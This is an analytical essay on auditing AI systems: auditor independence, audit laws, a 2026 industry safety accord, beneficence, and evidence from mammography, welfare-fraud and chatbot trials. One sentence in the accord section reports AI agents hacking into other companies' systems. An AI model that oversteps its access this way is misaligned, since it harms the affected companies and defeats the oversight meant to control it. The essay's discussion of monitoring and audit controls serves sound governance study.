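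The FTC's remedy suggests that it saw reliance on management as a serious weakness. In 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and a new order under which the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. Facebook must also report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users to the FTC and the assessor, normally within 30 days. Had a similar rule applied in 2015, Facebook would have had to report the Cambridge Analytica incident to PwC.

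### What makes an auditor's word credible?

A favourable audit report is good evidence only if an unfavourable one was possible. That depends mainly on the auditor's independence, access and competence, on what becomes public, and on what the auditor stands to lose by being wrong.

Who chooses and pays an auditor affects how truthfully the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when true emissions were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Later they also paid auditors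 for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Smoke audits are also easier to recheck than AI audits, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, whereas auditors often disagree about how to measure privacy. Still, the result is strong evidence that letting clients pick and pay their auditors, as is usual, can corrupt the findings, and that a different arrangement can largely correct this.

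An outsider such as ProPublica could not have seen Facebook's correspondence with Kogan, and a contractor sees such material only on terms the client accepts. A law that gives independent auditors a right to see it would avoid this trade-off between independence and access.

Few people have much experience of auditing AI. *Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work, but only 56 of its 152 survey respondents (37%) had ever taken part in an audit of an AI system. Twelve had done so as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party auditors and 11 as third-party auditors, and respondents could choose more than one role. In one of the study's ten interviews with leaders in the field, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point".

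That was in 2022, and the respondents may not represent the whole field. But the scan's recommendations address much of what went wrong at Facebook. They include compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings for peer review, standard ways of reporting harmful incidents, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation. The scan also recommends that auditors involve the people most likely to be harmed. Several interviewees ran firms that sold audits and could gain from compulsory ones, although that does not make the proposals wrong.

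Even when every audit is honest, certificates are less reliable if suppliers can hide failed audits. The demanding certifier discussed earlier passes one unsound product in ten. If a supplier with an unsound product can try five equally demanding auditors and reveal only a pass, it has about a 41% chance of getting a certificate, assuming the auditors' errors are independent. Almost every sound product would also pass eventually, so the chance that a certified product is sound would fall from 90% to about 71%. Requiring suppliers to disclose failed and abandoned audits would prevent this without making any audit stricter.

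Auditors also have more reason to check carefully if their mistakes can hurt them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. By contrast, Facebook alone paid the FTC's $5 billion penalty. An AI auditor whose contract excludes liability to patients risks mainly its reputation, and a client that never publishes the report protects that reputation too.

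### Is auditing a ritual?

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argues that auditing spread through British public life from the 1980s without much evidence that it worked. Because auditors cannot inspect everything an organisation does, they increasingly check its systems of control instead. Organisations respond by creating the records that auditors need. The audit then reassures people, even though nobody may have examined the quality of the underlying work.

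Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, so that a compliance department satisfies the auditor and nobody else changes anything. Or the audit may take over the work, as when nurses spend time documenting care instead of giving it. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

The Facebook case fits this account well. PwC examined a system of controls, its report provided reassurance, and the FTC responded to the failure by requiring a more demanding assessment.

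But checking controls is often reasonable. An auditor can't read every summary the hospital's software will write, and a good procedure for finding and correcting errors protects future patients in a way that checking a sample of past summaries does not. Some audits also uncover real faults, as the ICO's did at the recruitment companies. The Gujarat experiment shows that a better-designed audit can change how much factories pollute as well as what auditors report.

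Power's criticism is therefore strongest against audits that never check the outcome people care about. An auditor can respond by following some cases through to that outcome. At Facebook, that might have meant choosing ten developers who had broken the rules and finding out where the data went. At the hospital, it might mean tracing 50 summaries back to the original notes and forward to the prescriptions.

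### Building a market for auditors in the UK

The British government treats assurance partly as an industry to promote. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market. It values the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and suggests it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. Firms that provide independent assurance make up a relatively small part of the market.

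The roadmap proposes a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and terms for auditors' access to information. These measures address real weaknesses, although a voluntary code binds only firms that adopt it. The government that published the roadmap has since left office.

Its reasoning also links assurance closely to sales: audits demonstrate trustworthiness, which builds confidence and so encourages adoption. This holds only for systems that pass. A good audit market should sometimes reduce confidence and adoption, and a government that measures success by growth may not welcome that.

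### American laws on independent audits

American lawmakers have gone further towards requiring audits, starting with hiring. A New York City law, passed in 2021 and in effect since 2023, requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An audit requirement can therefore fail because employers decide that it doesn't apply to them.

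In 2026, three states passed measures on auditors of AI, aimed mostly at the most capable "frontier" models. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones.

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication |
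| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation |

The Illinois law deals most directly with the problems of the Facebook assessments, because it covers access and publication as well as the audit. But it concerns catastrophic risks. Developers must write their own framework for managing those risks, publish it and follow it, so a modest framework could be easy to satisfy. The law's main provisions don't require an auditor to check whether a model reveals patients' notes or benefits patients.

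California's register will let a hospital check that an auditor exists and that the state knows about it. Whether registration also indicates competence will depend on the standards the working groups produce.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from earlier that month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

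webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
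2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

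The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

This is the kind of structure Power describes. Only the internal controls have to examine the models, while the internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee check the controls or read reports about them. An auditor could also test the models independently, but the commitment requires only a check that the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate. PwC answered much the same question about Facebook. The accord does not list privacy or benefits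 to users among the areas for the controls to cover.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls. Under the accord, this could count as an independent assessment.

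Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would probably gain business from the article's remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. The gap is still real, and anyone can confirm it by reading the four commitments. Desai also concedes that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers, and proposes matching the requirements to the risks.

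A hospital whose supplier builds on one of these companies' models would want to read the outside auditor's report, but the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers requires the company to publish the findings. The accord still promises that the layers will give customers and the public confidence.

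## What does beneficence demand, and of whom?

Since the 1970s, medical researchers have worked under a principle of beneficence, which means promoting the good of others, and committees check their research plans against it. AI guidelines take the principle from medical research but don't provide for such committees, and they seldom specify who must do good, to whom, or how much.

### From medical research to AI

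In 1974, the US Congress set up a national commission to identify ethical principles for research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979, which the US health department (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission acknowledged that people often take beneficence to mean kindness beyond the call of duty, but it used the word for an obligation with two rules: do no harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms.

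These rules can conflict, because researchers often cannot learn what helps patients without exposing someone to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes the commission's response, in which researchers set out the risks, the benefits and any other ways of obtaining the benefits, and an ethics committee considers whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the probable benefits. So reviewers have been checking a form of beneficence for decades. But they check one study at a time, with a written plan and a defined group of participants, and they judge the study's expected effects rather than its actual ones.

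The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treated non-maleficence as a separate principle from beneficence in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979. Their other two principles are respect for autonomy and justice.

Floridi and Cowls (2019) brought the four principles from medicine into AI ethics in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They compared the 47 principles in six prominent sets of AI principles and found that the four from medicine, plus a fifth called explicability, covered them. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) had already based 20 recommendations to the European Commission on the same five principles in *AI4People*.

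Floridi and Cowls report that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI later largely adopted their framework. But the group's four principles, as Laine and colleagues list them, are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Of the framework's principles, only beneficence is missing. It appears only in a lower-level requirement, societal and environmental well-being, which ALTAI turned into questions mostly about harm.

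### Doing good and avoiding harm

A rule against causing harm applies to everyone equally. The hospital's supplier must not leak any patient's notes, and it could obey that rule by closing down. Beneficence, by contrast, requires action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people need not always follow rules of beneficence impartially, and breaking them rarely justifies legal punishment.

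People confuse the two principles when they discuss preventing harm. If the software warns a doctor about an allergy the doctor had overlooked, it provides a benefit by preventing a harm it did not cause, but if the software itself leaves the allergy out, it contributes to the harm.

Laine and colleagues found that studies of AI auditing often equate beneficence with non-maleficence, on the grounds that "do only good" and "do no harm" express similar values. *Ethics Testing* (2026), which proposes systematic tests for harms from generative AI, still equates them. It defines "Beneficence/non-maleficence" as "Do no harm" and takes its criteria from a list of harmful content, such as publishing someone's private details. Floridi and Cowls, however, insist that the two principles are distinct.

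An example shows why they are right. Suppose the hospital tries two products for a year:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Use | No doctor opens its summaries | Doctors read its summaries every day |
| Medication errors caused | 0 | 2 |
| Medication errors prevented | 0 | 40 |

An auditor who checks only for harm has to prefer Product A, even though a blank screen would pass that check equally well. The auditor could argue that Product A causes harm by wasting money that could have paid for a pharmacist, but showing this requires an assessment of benefit, because the product has to be compared with what the money would otherwise have achieved.

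Product B is not automatically acceptable either. The commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that researchers should not injure one person regardless of the benefit to others. The two patients Product B harmed are probably not among the 40 it helped, so an auditor should report both figures, not just the difference.

### A duty with no fixed amount

Kant and Mill both called beneficence an imperfect duty. Cullity explains in *Beneficence* that this means people must help others but may choose when and whom to help. A supplier that gives its software to rural clinics has not wronged the care homes that would also have liked it. An auditor therefore can't treat each failure to help as a violation, since every organisation fails to help almost everybody.

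The amount is just as unsettled. Kant thought that people should help according to their means, and that nobody could fix the limit in the abstract. Later philosophers have proposed limits that are very far apart. Suppose a well-off person gives 5% of their income to people in desperate need:

| Philosopher | What people owe | Is 5% enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Bernard Gert | Nothing, outside special roles such as nursing; helping is an ideal | More than enough |
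| Liam Murphy | A fair share, meaning what would work best if everyone did their part | Depends on the size of the share |
| Peter Singer, early work | Giving until more would cause the giver as much suffering as it relieves | Far too little |
| Peter Singer, later work | A more modest public standard, such as 10% | Too little |

Singer applies the demand to corporations as well as individuals. An auditor who asked whether an AI company did enough good would therefore face the same range of answers, and no law specifies which one to use.

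The latitude has limits. On one influential account, people must help when someone's basic interests are in serious danger, their help is necessary and likely to work, and helping is a small burden on them compared with the good it does. Suppose an engineer at the supplier, while looking into a fault, notices that a doctor has prescribed penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy. The supplier did not cause the danger, but the engineer clearly ought to call the hospital. An auditor could check whether the supplier has a procedure for such calls and whether its staff use it.

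Special roles also limit the latitude. Cullity points out that a nurse may not choose which of her own patients to look after. Professionals present themselves as serving some part of their clients' welfare, so clients are entitled to expect them to do so conscientiously. Even Gert accepts duties of this kind. Roles and promises are therefore a much better source of audit criteria than a general duty to do good.

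### Who should benefit?

A doctor usually knows which patient to help. The six documents that Floridi and Cowls compared describe the beneficiaries of AI much more broadly:

| Document | Who or what AI should benefit |
|---|---|
| Montreal Declaration | All sentient creatures |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* | Human beings, through their well-being |
| Asilomar AI Principles | The common good |
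| House of Lords report on AI | The common good and humanity |
| Tenets of the Partnership on AI | As many people as possible |
| Statement by the European Group on Ethics | Humanity, future generations and the planet |

In the larger collection of guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied, private companies tended to emphasise benefits to customers. Changing whose benefit counts can reverse an audit's verdict. Software that lets a poultry farm keep more birds in each shed benefits the farm that bought it, and perhaps shoppers, but it would probably fail a test based on the well-being of all sentient creatures.

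Auditors also need to know what counts as a benefit. Cullity describes three accounts of welfare, which can differ on whether, say, a companion chatbot benefits a user who enjoys it but gradually stops seeing friends. If welfare is pleasure, the chatbot may well benefit the user. If welfare is getting what one wants when not acting out of ignorance, the answer depends on whether the user would still want the chatbot after understanding its effects. The third account lists things that are good for people whether or not they appreciate them, typically including friendship, enjoyment, achievement and knowledge. On that account, the user has gained some enjoyment but lost some friendship.

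Medicine avoids part of this difficulty because a doctor's job, unlike a general-purpose assistant's, is limited mainly to the patient's health. An auditor of hospital software can therefore ask about medication errors or time with patients without judging whether the patients' lives are going well.

### Who owes the duty?

Floridi and Cowls ask whether humanity is the patient receiving AI as a treatment or the doctor prescribing it. They answer that people can be either, but that a small fraction of humanity develops systems that change the lives of almost everyone else. The principle that humanity should benefit from AI therefore doesn't specify who has the duty to provide that benefit.

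Several parties could bear the duty of beneficence for the hospital's software. One company builds the language model, the supplier turns it into a product, the hospital buys it and doctors use it. If patients gain nothing, each party can say that another was responsible.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, offers a way to divide the responsibility. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's important interests and must use it for that person. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants take on this role when they design a product to present itself as acting for its users and invite users to rely on it over time. When different companies build and run an assistant, each company's duties depend on what it controls. A company that decides what the assistant is trained to achieve owes users loyalty in that choice. One that controls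 monitoring and updates owes them care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties.

Companies can breach these duties without harming anyone. A developer that trained an assistant to maximise the time people spend on it, at their expense if necessary, would be disloyal even if no user was harmed. An auditor would miss this by looking only for injuries, but might catch it by reading the training objectives.

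Lange's account has gaps that matter to the hospital. The duties protect users, but the users of the note-summarising software are doctors, so the duties don't cover patients, who depend on the software without using it. Lange also leaves open who owes what when users run a freely downloadable model themselves, as a hospital might do to protect its notes.

A more basic objection comes from the traditional view in business ethics, which holds that a company's managers are already fiduciaries and owe that duty only to stockholders. Stakeholder theorists reply that managers also have obligations to customers, employees and others the company affects. Lange acknowledges that scholars have long disputed a similar proposal, which would treat digital services as fiduciaries for their users' information.

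Combining Lange's test of control with Cullity's point about roles may be enough for an audit. The hospital owes its patients care that helps them, so it must find out whether the software helps them. The supplier owes what it led the hospital to expect. The model's developer has promised patients nothing, but it is responsible for any claim that its model suits medical work.

### Beneficence in the audit literature

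The literature on AI auditing treats beneficence as a general goal rather than something to check, and Laine and colleagues report that it rarely defines the term. The 20 studies they counted under beneficence may overstate the attention it gets, because these studies mention benefits mainly to recommend another principle, such as transparency or privacy. Some of the benefits they describe come from better accountability and go to designers, regulators and auditors. A study can therefore count as discussing beneficence for describing auditing as useful, even if it doesn't examine whether the audited system helps anyone.

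That review stops in early 2022, but later work reports similar findings. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined ethics guidelines and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. It found that guidelines rarely discuss how developers ensure a positive effect on society's well-being. One model card addressed the subject by saying that a permissive licence makes AI more widely available. Wider availability is reasonable to value, but it doesn't show that anyone is better off.

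Jobin and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on harm partly reflects negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. Another likely reason is that harms are easier to specify. An auditor can look for a leaked record, but to assess well-being they must first define it, decide whose well-being to measure and choose a baseline.

### What can an auditor see at each level?

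Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, argues that the chance of checking beneficence depends on where the auditor looks:

| Level | Evidence of beneficence, according to Pinacho-Davidson | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The organisation's intent and stated mission | The supplier's website promises better care |
| Model | Ambiguous, because the model has many possible uses | The same model summarises notes and writes advertisements |
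| Application | Observable in the setting where people use it | Doctors use the summaries on a particular ward |

Pinacho-Davidson argues that companies selling access to large models reveal little about how they govern or train them, and that few regulators can force them to reveal more. Pinacho-Davidson therefore adopts the cybersecurity rule of trusting no component without checking it, and recommends concentrating audits on applications, where the purpose is known and the effects fall on real people.

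Mission statements are well known to be weak evidence. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, notes scholars' warnings that companies can publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability. The point about models is also sound, since nobody can add up the benefits of every use a general-purpose model might have.

But Pinacho-Davidson's method doesn't measure the benefits that it makes observable. It assesses beneficence through "explicit knowledge of the system's functional objectives". Knowing that the software is meant to save doctors time doesn't show that it saves any. The method replaces a company's broad intentions with a product's specific objectives, which are easier to test, but someone still has to test whether the product meets them.

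Auditors should also consider the other two levels. If a developer trained its model on very little Somali, every hospital that uses it for Somali-speaking patients may get poor results, so it makes sense to check for this once rather than at each hospital. At the governance level, auditors can look at a supplier's conduct as well as its mission statement. If the supplier withdrew a profitable feature because it did not help patients, that is much better evidence of beneficence than the statement.

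### Should auditors check only for harm?

There is a serious case for leaving benefit out of audits altogether. Adam Smith argued that people get their dinner from the self-interest of the butcher, brewer and baker, not from their benevolence. By the same reasoning, a hospital that keeps paying for software presumably finds it useful, and an auditor need not second-guess that judgment. One of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied proposed customer demand as proof of beneficence.

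Users can also judge for themselves what benefits them. Reasonable patients disagree about which treatments are worth having, and an auditor who ruled on what was good for them could easily become overbearing. Deciding who in society should gain from AI is a political matter, and voters have not chosen auditors to decide it. An audit limited to harm would also be cheaper and have clearer criteria, and it would fit the view that people should be penalized only for breaking rules against harm.

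These arguments work well for a recipe app or a video game, where the buyer is also the user, can quickly tell whether the product is any good, and can stop using it at any time. The arguments work much less well for the hospital, because patients, unlike Smith's customers tasting the bread, neither choose the software nor see its summaries, and the managers who buy it may care mainly about costs. Even when users choose a product themselves, demand is weak evidence that it benefits them, because people may keep using a product that flatters them or is hard to put down.

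Auditors also sometimes have to consider benefit to judge harm. No useful medical software is free of errors, and an auditor who accepts any error rate above zero is assuming that patients get something in return. An error rate of 0.2% may be acceptable if the software prevents many more errors than it causes, but even 0.01% is too high if it prevents none. Research ethics committees weigh risks against benefits for this reason.

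The political argument is right about who should decide, but elected politicians and hospital boards need evidence to decide well. An auditor can tell them that a system saves doctors 20 minutes a day and makes no difference to patients, and leave them to decide whether that is worth the money.

The best compromise is probably to require evidence of benefit when people cannot refuse a system or when its maker sells it by claiming a benefit. The auditor can then check whether the intended people have benefited, without needing a theory of how much good a company should do. A supplier could still make the check easy to pass by promising very little, such as "summaries of clinical notes". The hospital can prevent that by specifying in the contract who should benefit, how, and by how much.

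## How can an auditor show that an AI system does good?

Once the hospital's contract states the promised benefit, the auditor needs evidence that the people the note-summarising software is meant to help are better off than they would have been without it.

### What a finding of benefit needs

A complete finding of benefit has five parts:

| Part | At the hospital | The risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
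| A named group | Patients leaving the general wards | The supplier presents doctors' gains as patients' gains |
| An outcome that matters to the group | Errors in patients' medication lists | The auditor counts something easy, such as summaries written |
| A baseline | Similar wards without the software | The software gets credit for an improvement that was coming anyway |
| A time span | The first year of use | A brief effect looks permanent |
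| A count of the costs | Licence fees, time spent checking summaries, errors the software causes | A small benefit hides a larger loss |

An AI system's measured benefit often depends most on the baseline used for comparison. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that people used for one session after a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a questionnaire a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group. Without a control group, a developer could have credited the chatbot with the whole 9.8-point drop, although about three quarters of it would probably have happened anyway.

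Harms from an AI system are easy to miss because they can appear later or somewhere else. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial of colonoscopy in which doctors using AI detected precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In a separate study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun using AI routinely. That study only compared rates before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. An auditor who tested doctors only while the AI was switched on would miss such a harm.

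### Usage, satisfaction and accuracy

Suppliers usually have figures for usage, satisfaction and accuracy, but none of these shows a benefit. Doctors may open the software every day because the hospital requires it. They may like it because it writes well, and patients won't complain that it left out an allergy if they don't know about the omission. Satisfied users also seldom know how they would have fared without the product.

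A model's accuracy can look like an outcome, but it does not show how much the model helps the people who use it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who relied on the model's own score would have greatly overstated its benefit to the doctors.

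Usage and accuracy figures are more useful for ruling out a benefit than for showing one. If no doctor opens an AI system's summaries, or half of them are wrong, the auditor can skip an expensive study of their benefits.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening comes much closer to what an auditor needs. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every image, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system assigned each image to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

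The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a better measure than the number of cancers found, because it counts cancers that screening failed to catch in time.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
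| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, a difference of about 11 women in a trial this size, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, which means showing that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The interval's upper limit of 18% falls just inside that margin.

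An auditor could not certify the 12% as a clinically relevant improvement, although it may turn out to be one. The head of a breast imaging unit in Barcelona is less cautious and describes it as one in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers that screening detected, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

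Sensitivity would still have risen to 78% even if all the extra cancers had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76. Finding harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it hurts women, who may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy.

The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 were probably cancers that the next round of screening would have found, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been overdiagnosed. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra cancers suggest a genuine benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, though overdiagnosed cancers would often be small and not have spread either. Sánchez notes that the researchers did not measure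 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

An auditor could therefore certify some claims about the system and would have to refuse others:

| Claim | Certify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening detects a larger share of cancers | Yes | 80.5% against 73.8%, p = 0.031 |
| There are no more false alarms | Yes, to within a fraction of a percentage point | Specificity was the same, with narrow confidence intervals |
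| Interval cancers do not rise by more than 20% | Yes | The data rule out a rise above 18%, at the usual level of confidence |
| Interval cancers fall by 12% | No | The data also fit no change, or a rise |
| Fewer women die of breast cancer | No | The trial did not measure it |
| Screening costs less | No | Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, but the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness |
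| Other countries would get the same results | No | The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine |

The claim about deaths is still plausible. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British analysis, cites research in which women who took part in organised screening were roughly 20–30% less likely to die of breast cancer, although experts still debate the size of the benefit. If screening saves lives by finding cancers early, better detection should save more. An auditor can report that as an expectation, as long as the report keeps it separate from the findings.

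The best-supported benefit is to the health service. A programme that is short of radiologists can cut their reading time by nearly half while missing at most slightly more cancers, and possibly fewer. That is worthwhile, but auditors should state on the certificate which group benefits.

The certificate should also describe how radiologists used the AI. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* models what would happen if the AI read mammograms by itself. It would miss fewer cancers than two radiologists (85 against 144) and produce the largest gain in health, but it would also produce 4,097 false positives and cost an extra 1.35 million Singapore dollars. AI that assisted radiologists was better value. These estimates come from a model rather than from patients, but they are a good reason not to extend the Swedish findings to a hospital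 where AI reads mammograms by itself.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested, on a much smaller scale, whether an algorithm would bring the benefit the city had promised, and it didn't. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Three news organisations examined it with the city's cooperation and published their findings in 2025. One of them, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, also ran its own tests.

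Investigators can demand welfare applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Amsterdam hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people than caseworkers did, and that a larger share of those it flagged would have real errors in their applications. According to a forecast in one document, Smart Check would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

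So the city had named a group, chosen outcomes that mattered to that group, and made a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong. It also measured its caseworkers' errors and biases, which developers seldom do. Without that baseline, nobody could have told whether the algorithm was fairer than the caseworkers it would replace.

The city lacked the agreement of the people who were supposed to benefit. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, asked whether the system would help them. After several meetings, the council told the city to stop, calling the algorithm disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

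Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud algorithm on old applications, where a mistake could not affect anyone. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones to be wrongly flagged, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The developers changed the weight of each group's records in the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. In internal tests, the algorithm was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

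Then, in 2023, the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications:

| What the city hoped for | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Fewer people flagged for investigation | More people flagged |
| A larger share of flagged applications with real errors | Hardly any change from caseworkers |
| Wrongful flags spread evenly between groups | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others |

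The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

The evidence is weak on the baseline during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the algorithm. Lighthouse Reports says the algorithm had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on the caseworkers' earlier record, and a change in who applied that year could have affected the result.

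The pilot also doesn't rule out that such an algorithm could work. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low, a mistake the city could easily have corrected. More than half the applications in the training data needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. The project's manager wanted another year to improve the system. But raising the threshold would not have explained why the bias had reversed, and each further test would have exposed real applicants to wrongful investigations.

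An auditor could have certified a narrower finding, that Smart Check as tested did not deliver the promised benefits. That finding was enough to keep the city from using it on everyone. Before the pilot, the city had completed a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment, tested for bias and consulted experts, but none of this could have shown whether the algorithm would help.

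Stopping had a drawback too, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. A comparison with caseworkers also leaves out other uses of the money. One council member suggested hiring more people to talk to residents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

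### Do chatbots make people better off?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT has no single purpose, so it is hard to say which outcome an auditor should measure. Most trials have measured loneliness and mood.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the larger trials of chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. On average, people became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less.

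Neither change is evidence that the chatbot had an effect, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both. They also found that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

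*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing baseline by having people stop using AI assistants. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Half had to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the web addresses of 36 assistants.

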